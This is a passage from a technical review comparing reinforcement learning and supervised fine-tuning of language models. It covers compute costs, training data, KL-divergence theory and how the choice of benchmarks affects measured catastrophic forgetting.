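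The ratio is much smaller with fewer samples. Chen and colleagues used five answers per prompt and two epochs for both methods. With their drift penalty, GRPO would use about 8.3 times as much compute as SFT at equal answer lengths. A strong reasoning model may also write much longer demonstrations than the model in training would, which would lower the ratio. If they were four times as long, the 43-fold difference would shrink to about 11-fold.

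Larger groups take more compute, but they make the model more likely to learn from a hard prompt. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ answers in a group are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, and GRPO then learns nothing from the reward. At $p = 0.05$, this happens 77% of the time with five answers and 4% of the time with 64. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a small model failed all eight attempts on nearly half of the 256 prompts in a batch. An RL run can therefore use much of its compute on prompts that add nothing to its task gain.

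Operation counts also understate running time, since generating text one token at a time uses hardware less efficiently than training on finished text. SDFT gives a rough check, since it samples one answer, runs the teacher over it and trains the student, using about $10N$ operations per token, or 1.7 times as many as SFT. Joshi and colleagues estimate that the actual ratio for training was 1.9. *iSDFT* (2026) reports 38.1 minutes per epoch for SDFT on tool use with Qwen 2.5 7B, and considerably less for SFT. GRPO with 64 answers per prompt would need about 50 times as many operations per epoch as SDFT, so SDFT's modest overhead is a poor guide to how much compute RL needs.

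### What SFT could do with the extra compute

In the worked example, matching RL's compute would mean running SFT for about 85 epochs on the same answers. Training for that long would probably hurt SFT's results, so the comparison would give a poor picture of what SFT can do. *EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples for between 1 and 32 epochs. Performance on tasks outside the training domain peaked at 2 to 4 epochs and then declined, while longer training brought diminishing returns within the domain.

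Extra epochs seem to be a poor substitute for a well-chosen learning rate, though neither test described here covered every combination of rate and batch size. Joshi and colleagues extended SFT on science from two epochs to three at low learning rates. The gain rose modestly and retention hardly changed, but two epochs at a higher rate still produced a larger gain. In the earlier test by Chen and colleagues, ten epochs at a low rate also did not match training at a higher rate.

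In Joshi and colleagues' run on science followed by tool use, catastrophic forgetting began early in training. They concluded that training for fewer epochs would not have prevented it.

A wider sweep is a better use of the compute. The RL budget would cover 43 two-epoch SFT runs, enough to run the 21-setting grid from Joshi and colleagues twice. This count leaves out the compute for evaluating each model, which can be considerable. Joshi and colleagues put SDFT's compute at 1.9 times that of SFT for training alone but only 1.3 times with evaluation included, which implies that evaluating an SFT model took about twice as much compute as training it. At the same proportions, the RL budget in the example would cover about 15 SFT runs with evaluation, still enough to carry out their four-run search three times.

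The compute could also be used to repair the model after SFT. The original SDFT study, by Shenfeld and colleagues, included a baseline that followed SFT with a "re-invoke" stage meant to restore earlier abilities. This stage cut the average drop in those abilities from 12.1 to 5.3 points after training on science and from 9.5 to 1.8 after training on tool use, while new-task accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. It removed more than half of SFT's forgetting on both tasks, though SDFT still caused less forgetting.

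A researcher can also give SFT no extra compute. If SFT then matches RL, the result is stronger because SFT used less compute. If RL does better, a wider SFT sweep or a repair stage might have closed the gap.

### An RL stage that cost less than SFT

RL is not always the more expensive method. Limozin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with SFT and then with a short RL stage, using answers of about 4,200 tokens in both. SFT went through 46,000 examples three times, which cost

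$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 4{,}200 \times 46{,}000 \times 3 \approx 2.43 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. The RL stage lasted 50 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, and cost

$$8 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 4{,}200 \times 8 \times 128 \times 50 \approx 1.20 \times 10^{19}$$

The RL stage used about half as much compute as the SFT stage because it had far fewer steps. Each RL step took about 21 times as many operations as an SFT step, but SFT ran for about 2,160 steps. The standard RL stage in the same study had 500 steps and would have used about five times as much compute as SFT at the same answer length. The number of training steps can therefore affect total compute more than the extra operations for sampling. Because the two stages ran one after the other, this comparison doesn't show which method reaches a given gain with less compute.

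### The cost of answers and tuning

The formulas above leave out the work of writing or generating SFT's answers. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, include it when they compare ways of training on hard reasoning problems. If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average to produce one correct answer. This takes about $2NL/p$ of compute, where $N$ is the size of the model generating the answers. For their maths task, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one that reached the right result, which gave them usable answers for 96% of the prompts.

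Including the cost of answers can reverse which method looks cheaper. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the answers for SFT. The following estimates are in billions of operations per token of answer, assuming equal lengths and a single attempt per prompt from the larger model:

| Model trained | SFT training, two epochs | Writing SFT's answers | GRPO, two epochs |
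|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 96 | 140 | 800 |
| 1 billion parameters | 12 | 140 | 100 |

For the 8B model, GRPO still uses over three times as much compute as SFT, even when the SFT total includes generating the answers. For the 1B model, SFT uses about 1.5 times as much as GRPO on the same count. However, a researcher can reuse the same answers in every SFT run, while each GRPO run must sample new ones. Over a sweep of 21 runs for the 1B model, SFT would use 392 units of compute and GRPO 2,100. If the demonstrations are already published, a researcher needs almost no compute to obtain them.

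A method's total compute also includes discarded runs. Training every combination in Shenfeld and colleagues' grid once would take nearly ten times as much compute for RL as for SFT if answer lengths were equal, even though RL had 10 combinations and SFT had 80. In the sweeps by Joshi and colleagues, SDFT needed twice as many runs as SFT and each run used 1.9 times the training compute, so its full sweep used about 3.8 times as much.

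RL could offset some of this extra compute if it needed less tuning. Suppose training one SFT model takes 1 unit of compute and evaluating any model takes 2, as the figures from Joshi and colleagues imply. A four-run SFT search then takes 12 units, while a single GRPO run with the settings of Chen and colleagues takes about 10.3. If one GRPO run reliably gave a good result, RL would use slightly less compute than properly tuned SFT. With 64 answers per prompt, a single RL run would take about 45 units, far more than the SFT search. Nobody has yet shown how many runs GRPO needs for a reliably good trade-off between gain and drop.

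### When updates round to nothing

Steps are also hard to compare because some may leave most parameters unchanged. Many researchers train in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing each value with only about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0000076 apart, so an update of 0.00001 would change a parameter stored there, but an update of 0.000001 would be lost to rounding. Even a thousand of these smaller updates would leave the parameter unchanged if the result were rounded after each one.

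RL is more prone to this because its noisy gradients can keep many of AdamW's updates well below the learning rate. Earlier work had reported that RL changes only a small share of a model's parameters while SFT changes most of them, which seemed to be a possible reason RL forgets less.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that rounding caused this pattern in their models. When they repeated the training in float32, which has much finer spacing between values, the updates were no longer sparse, but the models performed identically. Sparse updates therefore can't explain RL's advantage in their experiments, and counting unchanged parameters is a poor way to judge how much a method has disturbed a model.

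The same effect could weaken SFT at low learning rates. If a training program stores the parameters only in bfloat16, SFT may learn less than its learning rate suggests, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it needs a higher rate. Keeping a float32 copy of the parameters for the optimiser avoids this. Researchers who include very low rates in a comparison should use the same precision for both methods and report it.

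Software bugs can also use compute without contributing to learning. Limozin and colleagues found a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, that affected runs with the optimiser on the CPU. Programs often split a batch into pieces to save memory, and the bug passed only the first piece's gradients to the optimiser. With a batch of 64 examples in eight equal pieces, each step would have learned from only eight examples while using the compute for all 64. If the bug affected only the SFT half of a comparison with RL, the logged compute could match even though the SFT run had learned from far fewer examples than intended.

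### Which match suits which question

None of the studies of forgetting named so far compares RL and SFT with both gain and total compute matched. The frontiers from Shenfeld and colleagues match gain, while Chen and colleagues gave both methods two epochs. Joshi and colleagues plotted accuracy on both tasks in their two-task sequence against the number of training examples seen, but for SFT and SDFT rather than RL. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) increases the compute for SFT and RL separately from the same starting checkpoint, but it studies how well models handle unfamiliar versions of a task, not whether they keep unrelated abilities.

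One way to match both task gain and compute is to find $D_m(g, C)$, the smallest drop that method $m$ reaches at a gain of at least $g$ when its answers, training runs and evaluations together use no more than $C$ compute. As $C$ grows, $D_m(g, C)$ approaches the method's true frontier, or at least the part of it that the sweep can reach. This limit is hard to reach with RL. Shenfeld and colleagues note that RL on large language models takes too much compute to run easily to convergence, which is partly why they also studied a small image classifier.

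For the scientific question of what each method does to a model, the methods should be compared at equal gain, each with enough compute that more tuning no longer helps. The amounts of compute don't have to be equal. To test whether RL forgets less only because it gets 43 times as much compute, one can give SFT more compute in a useful form, such as a wider sweep, and see whether it forgets less at the same gain. If SFT's forgetting stops falling while it still forgets more than RL, lack of compute is unlikely to be the cause.

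A developer choosing a method has a limited budget, so the relevant comparison fixes $C$ and counts all the compute each method would need. In the reruns of MMLU with the 8B model, the gentler SFT run did about as well as GRPO. GRPO would have needed 6.7 times as much training compute at equal answer lengths, so a developer who already had good demonstrations would have little reason to choose it. With the 1B model, GRPO was better on both gain and drop, at about 8.3 times the training compute. That extra compute is more likely to be worthwhile for a developer who trains a model once and serves it to millions of users than for one who retrains every week.

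## Matching the training data and the distance moved from the starting model

Two runs with equal task gains and compute can still differ in their training data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for science. Chen and colleagues used answers from Llama 3.3 70B for SFT. In both studies, RL trained on the model's own answers. If RL causes less forgetting, the reason could be its update rule or the answers it trained on. If the reason is the answers, SFT on answers similar to the model's own should also cause less forgetting.

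### Changing one ingredient at a time

GRPO differs from SFT in two main ways: it trains on answers from the current model, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested each combination on their science task:

| | Answers from the current model | Answers from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 1–0 REINFORCE | SFT |
| Right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

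1–0 REINFORCE amounts to SFT on correct answers that the model has just written, since wrong answers have no weight. SimPO trains on pairs. Here the right answer $y_w$ came from the SFT data and the wrong one $y_l$ from an external model, and the loss for a pair was

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - 1\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one.

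The trade-off between gain and forgetting was much the same for 1–0 REINFORCE as for GRPO, and for SimPO as for SFT. So the protection against forgetting seems to come from training on the model's own current answers rather than from learning from mistakes, at least on this task.

The REINFORCE runs by Chen and colleagues, which also gave wrong answers no weight, had mostly similar results. For the two larger models, REINFORCE caused no forgetting on MMLU or Countdown. The results on IFEval are less consistent. With Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE gained about as much as GRPO but caused 7.7 points of forgetting, more than twice as much as GRPO. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it gained only a third as much as GRPO and caused 2.9 points of forgetting, while GRPO caused almost none. Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage estimate mainly affects the gain, but on instruction following it may also reduce forgetting.

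Removing GRPO's drift penalty left the trade-off about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval, where the penalty appears to help.

### Giving SFT answers closer to the model's own

The reverse experiment keeps SFT's update but changes the answers it trains on. Chen and colleagues' learning-rate test included one version, Self-SFT, which samples five answers per prompt from the starting model and trains on the correct ones. Self-SFT did not reliably reduce forgetting. After training on IFEval, Llama 3.2 1B dropped 6.9 points with its own answers and 26.2 with the 70B model's, but after training on MMLU, it dropped 34.6 points with its own answers and 28.9 with the 70B model's.

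One explanation is that the answers stop being on-policy as soon as the model changes. But these runs used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 128 on MMLU and IFEval, the settings that caused much avoidable forgetting in the reruns by Joshi and colleagues. The control therefore shows that a model's own initial answers don't protect it from forgetting at aggressive settings, though they might still help at less aggressive ones.

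Iterative-SFT replaces the training answers at the start of every epoch. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B this way on IFEval and MMLU until the models matched ordinary SFT's accuracy on the new task, and found little or no forgetting. This is stronger evidence than the Self-SFT result, because the method still uses SFT's update and the new-task accuracy is at least comparable. It also suggests that the answers need not be perfectly up to date, which would save some of the compute RL uses for sampling.

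Another control was SFT on answers collected during a GRPO run. It improved task performance slightly less than GRPO did and caused slightly more forgetting, so it kept most of RL's benefit.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, ran a similar test on a task the model could not do at all. They cut images into nine pieces, shuffled them, and trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, to give the original order. SFT used one of three kinds of answer: the bare solution, the solution with reasoning by GPT-4o, or correct answers with reasoning from a model already trained by GRPO. They repeated the comparison on maths with the text model Qwen 2.5. The accuracies for the 7B models, in per cent, were:

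| Training | Jigsaw (new task) | RefCOCO (earlier ability) | Maths (new task) | IFEval (earlier ability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0 | 32.1 | 80.6 |
| GRPO | 75 | 89.4 | 49.3 | 80.5 |
| SFT, bare solutions | 80 | 32.9 | 30.3 | 57.2 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | 78 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 64.4 |
| SFT, GRPO-trained model's reasoning | 81 | 81.4 | 53.4 | 80.0 |

RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate the object that a phrase describes. After SFT on jigsaws, the model lost 37.5 points on RefCOCO when the training data contained GPT-4o's reasoning and 8.6 points when it contained the GRPO-trained model's reasoning, although the second run scored higher on jigsaws. On the text task, SFT on the GRPO-trained model's answers produced a larger gain than GRPO and left the IFEval score almost unchanged.

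The jigsaw runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, which kept forgetting low in some of the reruns by Joshi and colleagues. Low-rate SFT on another model's answers can therefore work well on one task and badly on another, and the source of the answers still matters at these settings. Some of the loss may be superficial, since the model trained on bare solutions often answered RefCOCO questions with a list of numbers instead of the required format. GRPO also kept 8 points more on RefCOCO than the best SFT run, so SFT on GRPO's answers didn't reproduce all of its advantage there. But GRPO scored 6 points lower on the jigsaw task, which may explain part of that difference.

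This form of SFT takes a lot of compute because it needs a GRPO-trained model to write the answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried stopping GRPO after 5,472 steps, a fifth of the full run, when the 3B or 7B model still solved fewer than 5% of the jigsaws. They attached the correct solution to the reasoning the model had written and ran SFT on the result. New-task accuracy and retention were both close to those of SFT on the fully trained model's answers. The benefit seems to have come from the familiar wording and style of the reasoning, since the model that wrote it could barely do the task.

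Even a strong teacher's answers may suit one student better than another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B than in Qwen3 14B. The Qwen student even beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The paper attributes the difference to how well each student matched the teacher. However, Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not, so Gemma may have had more abilities to lose.

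### How correct answers can damage other abilities

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* offers an explanation in which the harm comes from the teacher's style. Suppose that a model answers "2 + 2" with "4", "four", "5" or "five", each with probability 0.25, and the teacher always writes "four". In the paper's simple linear model, one update changes each answer's score by the following amounts, multiplied by the learning rate:

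| Answer | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.25 | +0.125 |
| four | +0.75 | +0.125 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| five | −0.25 | −0.125 |

SFT on the answer "four" raises its probability and lowers that of every other answer, including "4", which is also correct. RL rewards both correct forms equally. Both methods train the model to give the right number, but SFT also trains it to write the number as a word rather than a digit.

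Because prompts share parameters, this preference for one style can carry over to a prompt from an earlier task and outweigh the evidence for the correct answer. The paper proves that SFT can introduce errors this way even when every demonstration is correct, whereas RL introduces none. In the idealised version without sampling noise, this difference disappears if the teacher has no preferred style, and SFT's errors fade if training continues long enough with small steps.

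The result for RL assumes that the starting model has no preference between equally correct forms. A real language model has many such preferences, and RL can strengthen them. If "4" started with probability 0.4 and "four" with 0.1, the update would raise the score of "4" four times as much as that of "four".

Zhang and colleagues explain the role of style through perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It is low when a model finds a text unsurprising. The GRPO-trained model's answers had lower perplexity under the starting model than GPT-4o's did. Let $u$ be a new training answer and $v$ a piece of earlier knowledge. After one small gradient step on $u$ with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of $v$ changes by approximately

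$$\eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u)$$

This is symmetric in $u$ and $v$, so if learning the earlier knowledge made an answer more likely, training on that answer should support the earlier knowledge. The argument is suggestive but incomplete, because different parts of pretraining could have made the answer likely instead.

Another theory attributes the difference to the training objective. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) treat a model as a mixture of an old behaviour with weight $\beta$ and a new behaviour with weight $1-\beta$. If the two don't overlap, the loss for SFT on new-task data alone contains the term $\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$. This term falls from 0.69 at $\beta = 0.5$ to 0.11 at $\beta = 0.1$ and zero at $\beta = 0$, so the best solution abandons the old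 behaviour entirely. The target for RL is a mixture that gives the old behaviour a weight $\alpha$, and the best solution keeps that weight.

But here the RL target already contains the old behaviour and the SFT target doesn't. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data shows the old behaviour, SFT also keeps a weight of $\lambda$ on it. The theory also models RL with a drift penalty, so it can't fully explain the result in *RL's Razor*, where RL retained more than SFT without one.

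### The closest distribution that earns full reward

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that RL tends to find the solution nearest to the starting model. Return to the Countdown prompt with the numbers 3, 7 and 25 and the target 46. Suppose the starting model writes "25 + 3 × 7" with probability 0.3, "7 × 3 + 25" with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Many distributions over the two correct answers would earn full reward:

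| Probability of 25 + 3 × 7 | Probability of 7 × 3 + 25 | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

The KL here is $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where $q$ is a new distribution and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The closest $q$ keeps the original 3-to-1 ratio and removes the wrong answers. SFT on the demonstration "7 × 3 + 25" trains the model toward the most distant of the four.

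The general rule follows from splitting the divergence. If $S$ is the set of correct answers and $q$ puts all its probability there, then

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log \pi_0(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals the starting model's distribution over correct answers. Sampling from the starting model and discarding wrong answers produces this distribution.

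The theorem in *RL's Razor* extends this to policy-gradient training by treating it as two alternating steps. One step removes wrong answers from the current model's distribution, and the other fits the model to what remains. Under the theorem's assumptions, repeating these steps leads to the full-reward distribution with the lowest $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ among those the model can represent.

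The proof assumes a finite set of possible answers and a reward of 0 or 1. The distributions that the model can represent must form an exponential family and include one that earns full reward. Each fit must be exact, or the sum of the fitting errors must be finite. Neural networks generally don't represent an exponential family, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. And if every answer keeps a nonzero probability, the model can approach full reward but never reach it.

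RL may be biased toward nearby solutions without finding the nearest one. Under the linear model's RL update, the first correct answer in the Countdown example gets a push of $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ and the second gets $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. Small steps therefore raise the ratio between them above the 3 to 1 of the closest solution. Even so, a model that ended up writing only the more common answer would be nearer to the start than one that copied the rarer answer from a demonstration.

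Reinforcement learning may also have to move far from the starting model to learn a new task. When Chen and colleagues moved the new-task hump further from the starting point in their two-hump simulation, training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

### Testing the idea on digits

To test whether closeness itself reduces forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a task small enough to calculate the closest solution. Given an image of a handwritten digit, a small network had to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 6 it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They first trained the network on 500 digit images and 500 images of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

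The experiment compared RL with SFT on three sets of labels. The first labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The second chose 0 or 4 at random for each even digit and 1 or 5 for each odd one. The third, called the oracle, was sampled from the starting network's own probabilities after labels with the wrong parity were removed. The sweep covered 15 learning rates and produced about 500 models per method, counting checkpoints during training.

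RL retained more than SFT did with either of the first two sets of labels. With the oracle labels, SFT retained more than RL and had the best trade-off of all. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched that network on both tasks, within noise. So in this setting, SFT can equal or beat RL when it has suitable labels, and RL contributes a way to find them.

The oracle result is hard to reconcile with the heavy forgetting that Self-SFT caused in language models. Self-SFT makes its training data by discarding a model's wrong answers, so in principle its target is also the distribution closest to the starting model. But a close target doesn't guarantee that the run will end near the starting model. The results likely differ because the digit task has only ten labels, so training on many images reveals the whole distribution. A language model is trained on at most five of the countless possible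 answers to a prompt, and repeated training on those few texts can make it reproduce them rather than keep its original variety. A high learning rate would make this worse.

### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the starting and trained networks on the new task, and the results followed a single curve. The two arbitrary labelings shared this curve even though their gain–forgetting frontiers differed. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). For language models, $R^2$ was 0.71.

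These fits use the forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, whereas the theorem concerns the reverse KL. The reverse KL did nearly as well on digits, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved did much worse, with $R^2$ values of 0.34 to 0.58.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across two small models, three tasks and three methods, the correlation between forward KL and drop was 0.52. They estimated KL from 100 examples for each case:

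| Model | New task | Self-SFT drop | Self-SFT KL | SFT drop | SFT KL | GRPO drop | GRPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| | MMLU | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| | Countdown | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1254.7 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 47.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| | MMLU | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
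| | Countdown | 19.5 | 896.1 | 29.5 | 846.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

The overall correlation is low partly because it pools the tasks. KL is far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks, even for GRPO, which forgot almost nothing there. Within each task, the correlation is 0.75 on IFEval and 0.90 on both MMLU and Countdown. Each of these figures comes from only six runs, but they suggest that KL should not be compared across tasks.

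Even within a task, KL mostly separates GRPO from the two kinds of SFT. It is a poor way to rank Self-SFT against SFT, since the run with the larger KL had the smaller drop in four of the six pairs. Davion and Rui had found that KL predicted forgetting only weakly among runs that forgot little, and it seems to predict it no better among runs that forgot a lot.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* raises a different objection. It found that RL preserved more of Qwen 2.5 3B's earlier abilities than SFT did, even though the RL model had a larger KL from the starting model. The paper also examined the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, to find the set of heads, or circuit, used for science questions. The RL model kept about 68% of the starting model's circuit and the SFT model about 52%.

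The difference between RL and supervised fine-tuning also depended on accuracy on the new task. The two methods looked similar when accuracy was low, and the difference grew as accuracy rose. In the highest-accuracy group, above 65%, RL kept 15.8 points more of the circuit than supervised fine-tuning did.

This evidence has several weaknesses. The study covers one model and gives no KL values, so the size of the discrepancy is unknown. It also defines KL on the retention tasks, whereas *RL's Razor* defines it on the new task. Its RL run started from the SFT model, so it tests adding RL after SFT. RL kept more of the original circuit, which suggests it may have restored something that SFT had disrupted.

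### Distance on which task?

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the distance that limits forgetting is the one on earlier tasks. Suppose an earlier task's reward varies by at most $B$ and its answers have at most $H$ tokens. Let $\bar K$ be the average KL per token between the old and new models, measured on text that the old model writes for that task. Then

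$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar K}$$

With a reward of 0 or 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a KL of 0.0001 per token limits the change in accuracy to 10 points. At 0.01 per token the limit is 100 points, so it doesn't constrain accuracy. A small distance on the earlier task therefore guarantees retention, but a large distance doesn't imply forgetting. The circuit study's result is compatible with this bound because the RL model could have moved further from the starting model on the retention tasks while still answering correctly.

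There is no such guarantee for KL on the new task. It can be a proxy only when the new and earlier tasks are similar enough that the model changes in similar ways on both. The digit experiment may have been a favourable case because one small network handled both kinds of image.

Luo and colleagues trained models on a sequence of five image-reasoning tasks using GRPO, with and without its usual KL penalty on the current task. The penalty consistently reduced learning, but it improved final accuracy for only some of the three model sizes they tried. With Qwen3-VL 4B, adding the penalty lowered average accuracy immediately after each task from 59.3% to 58.7% but raised accuracy at the end of the sequence from 48.5% to 52.2%.

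### Why matching on KL is a different comparison

Suppose KL predicts forgetting, and RL forgets less because it can learn the task while moving less from the starting model. Comparing RL and SFT at equal KL would then remove the advantage under study.

For example, take a task on which the drop is $4K^2$ for both methods, where $K$ is the KL from the starting model. Three invented runs might look like this:

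| Run | Gain | KL | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SFT, full run | 25 | 1.5 | 9 |
| SFT, stopped early | 12 | 0.5 | 1 |

SFT forgets nine times as much as RL when the two are matched on task gain. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, they forget the same amount, but this doesn't mean that RL has no advantage, because SFT has learned less than half as much.

Matching on KL can show whether RL protects a model's existing abilities in some way beyond keeping it close to the starting model. If runs with equal KL still lost different amounts of existing ability, which seems possible given the circuit study, distance would not fully explain forgetting. Matching on gain shows a developer which method would preserve more existing ability for the same improvement on the new task.

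The same reasoning applies to controls that match the training data. If SFT on a GRPO-trained model's answers causes as little forgetting as GRPO, that suggests RL limits forgetting through the answers it trains on. A developer who has only GPT-4o's answers still faces the original gap in forgetting between SFT and GRPO.

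## How the choice of benchmarks changes measured forgetting

The drop is an average over whichever benchmarks a researcher includes, so the same trained model can show a large drop on one retention suite and almost none on another. A general-purpose model has far more abilities than any suite can cover, and researchers don't sample them at random. They mostly pick well-known tests that software can grade. The main studies chose as follows:

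| Study | Retention suite | Tests that grade text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two of MMLU, IFEval and Countdown, plus MATH and two safety tests | 4 or 5 of 5 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues (SDFT study) | MMLU, HellaSwag (common sense), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), HumanEval, IFEval | 2 of 6 |
| Joshi and colleagues | The same six with extra coding problems, plus MATH and two safety tests | 5 of 9 |
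| Lai and colleagues | MMMU (college-level problems with images), MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU), POPE (whether a model reports objects that are not in the image) | 3 of 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues (image experiments) | 11 benchmarks, including RefCOCO, document reading, POPE and MMMU | 11 of 11 |
| Luo and colleagues | 11 scores from ten image benchmarks, including maths, charts, documents and counting | 11 of 11 |

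In the first three suites, the remaining tests are multiple choice. The proportions matter because the two kinds of test can fall by very different amounts. If a fraction $w$ of a suite's benchmarks need free-form answers, then

$$\text{Drop} = w\,D_{\text{free}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{choice}}$$

where $D_{\text{free}}$ and $D_{\text{choice}}$ are the average drops within each group. Suppose a run loses 30 points on every free-form benchmark and 5 on every multiple-choice one. Its drop is 13 points on the suite from the SDFT study, 19 on the nine-ability suite, and 30 on the suite that Chen and colleagues used when MMLU was the new task. The published SFT drops differ in the same direction, at 9.5 to 12.1 points in the SDFT study and as much as 38.5 in the work by Chen and colleagues. Their models, tasks and settings also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the benchmarks.

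Two real runs show the effect without those complications. After training Qwen 2.5 7B on the bar exam, Joshi and colleagues reported scores on every benchmark for the SFT and SDFT runs with the best joint scores. Averaging different subsets of those scores gives these drops:

| Benchmarks included | SFT drop | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|
| All nine abilities | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| The six abilities from the SDFT study | 7.9 | 5.0 |
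| MMLU, IFEval, MATH and the two safety tests | 13.1 | 8.3 |
| The four multiple-choice tests | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| IFEval only | 22.9 | 23.3 |
| MATH only | 19.4 | 2.3 |

SFT caused more than eight times as much forgetting as RL on maths, but a study that tested only instruction following would have found no difference between the two methods.

### Free-form and multiple-choice tests

The gap between free-form and multiple-choice tests is widest at high learning rates. At 0.0001, the highest rate Joshi and colleagues tried, the free-form group's score fell by about 20 to 49 points across the three new tasks and both methods, while the multiple-choice group's score fell by 3 to 8.

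Part of this difference is a floor effect. Each WinoGrande question has two options, so a model that guesses gets about half of them right. Qwen 2.5 7B started at 71%, so it could lose only about 21 points before reaching chance. On average, the four multiple-choice tests started about 33 points above chance. The free-form tests started at 61% on average, and their floor is close to zero, although the jailbreak test started at 21.5% and so could lose at most 21.5 points. As a share of the points they could lose, the multiple-choice group lost roughly 9 to 25% and the free-form group 33 to 80%, so the floor effect explains some of the difference between the groups but not most of it.

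Forgetting also varies between benchmarks in the same group. In the aggressive SFT run on tool use, TruthfulQA fell by 11.8 points, while MMLU fell by 1.3 and WinoGrande rose by 2.4. Averaging all four multiple-choice benchmarks would make it look as if performance had barely changed.

Measured forgetting seems to depend on whether the model has to write its answer, rather than on whether the question offers options. For tests such as MMLU, evaluation software can compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so the model never has to write one. The image studies instead take the answer from the model's text, and even multiple-choice scores can collapse under this method. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B model on bare jigsaw solutions, its score fell from 62.8% to 0.0% on MMStar, a four-option test where guessing would score about 25%. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no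 questions, its score fell from 86.2% to 16.3%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the grader often could not find a valid answer.

### Lost ability or lost answer format

A low score on a free-form test can mean that the model can no longer solve the problems or that it now presents its answers differently. Either would cause trouble for users, but a changed format is probably much easier to fix.

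Some of the measured forgetting may reflect changes in answer format. Joshi and colleagues marked a MATH answer correct only if the right result appeared in a box at the end, while the science and bar-exam tasks trained the model to put a letter between answer tags. A model that also used the tags for maths could lose marks for correct work. Accepting maths answers in either the box or the tags would be an easy first check. Joshi and colleagues also wrote their own grader for the coding problems, because the standard one for MBPP, one of the two coding benchmarks, penalised harmless differences in formatting.

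Joshi and colleagues suggest a stronger test, but did not run it, in which the free-form problems are converted to multiple choice. If a model fell from 72% to 53% on written maths but stayed at 60% when picking from four answers to the same problems, the result would favour difficulty producing answers over a loss of knowledge as the explanation. The comparison needs the starting model's scores in both formats, because choosing an answer can be easier than finding one. It is also less informative for problems that need long working, because comparing the probabilities of four answers gives the model no chance to work anything out.

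Another test is to change the prompt. After training on all seven tasks in their sequence, Lai and colleagues evaluated each model twice on the general benchmarks, once asking for reasoning before the answer and once asking for the answer directly. Some of the changes from the starting model, in percentage points, were:

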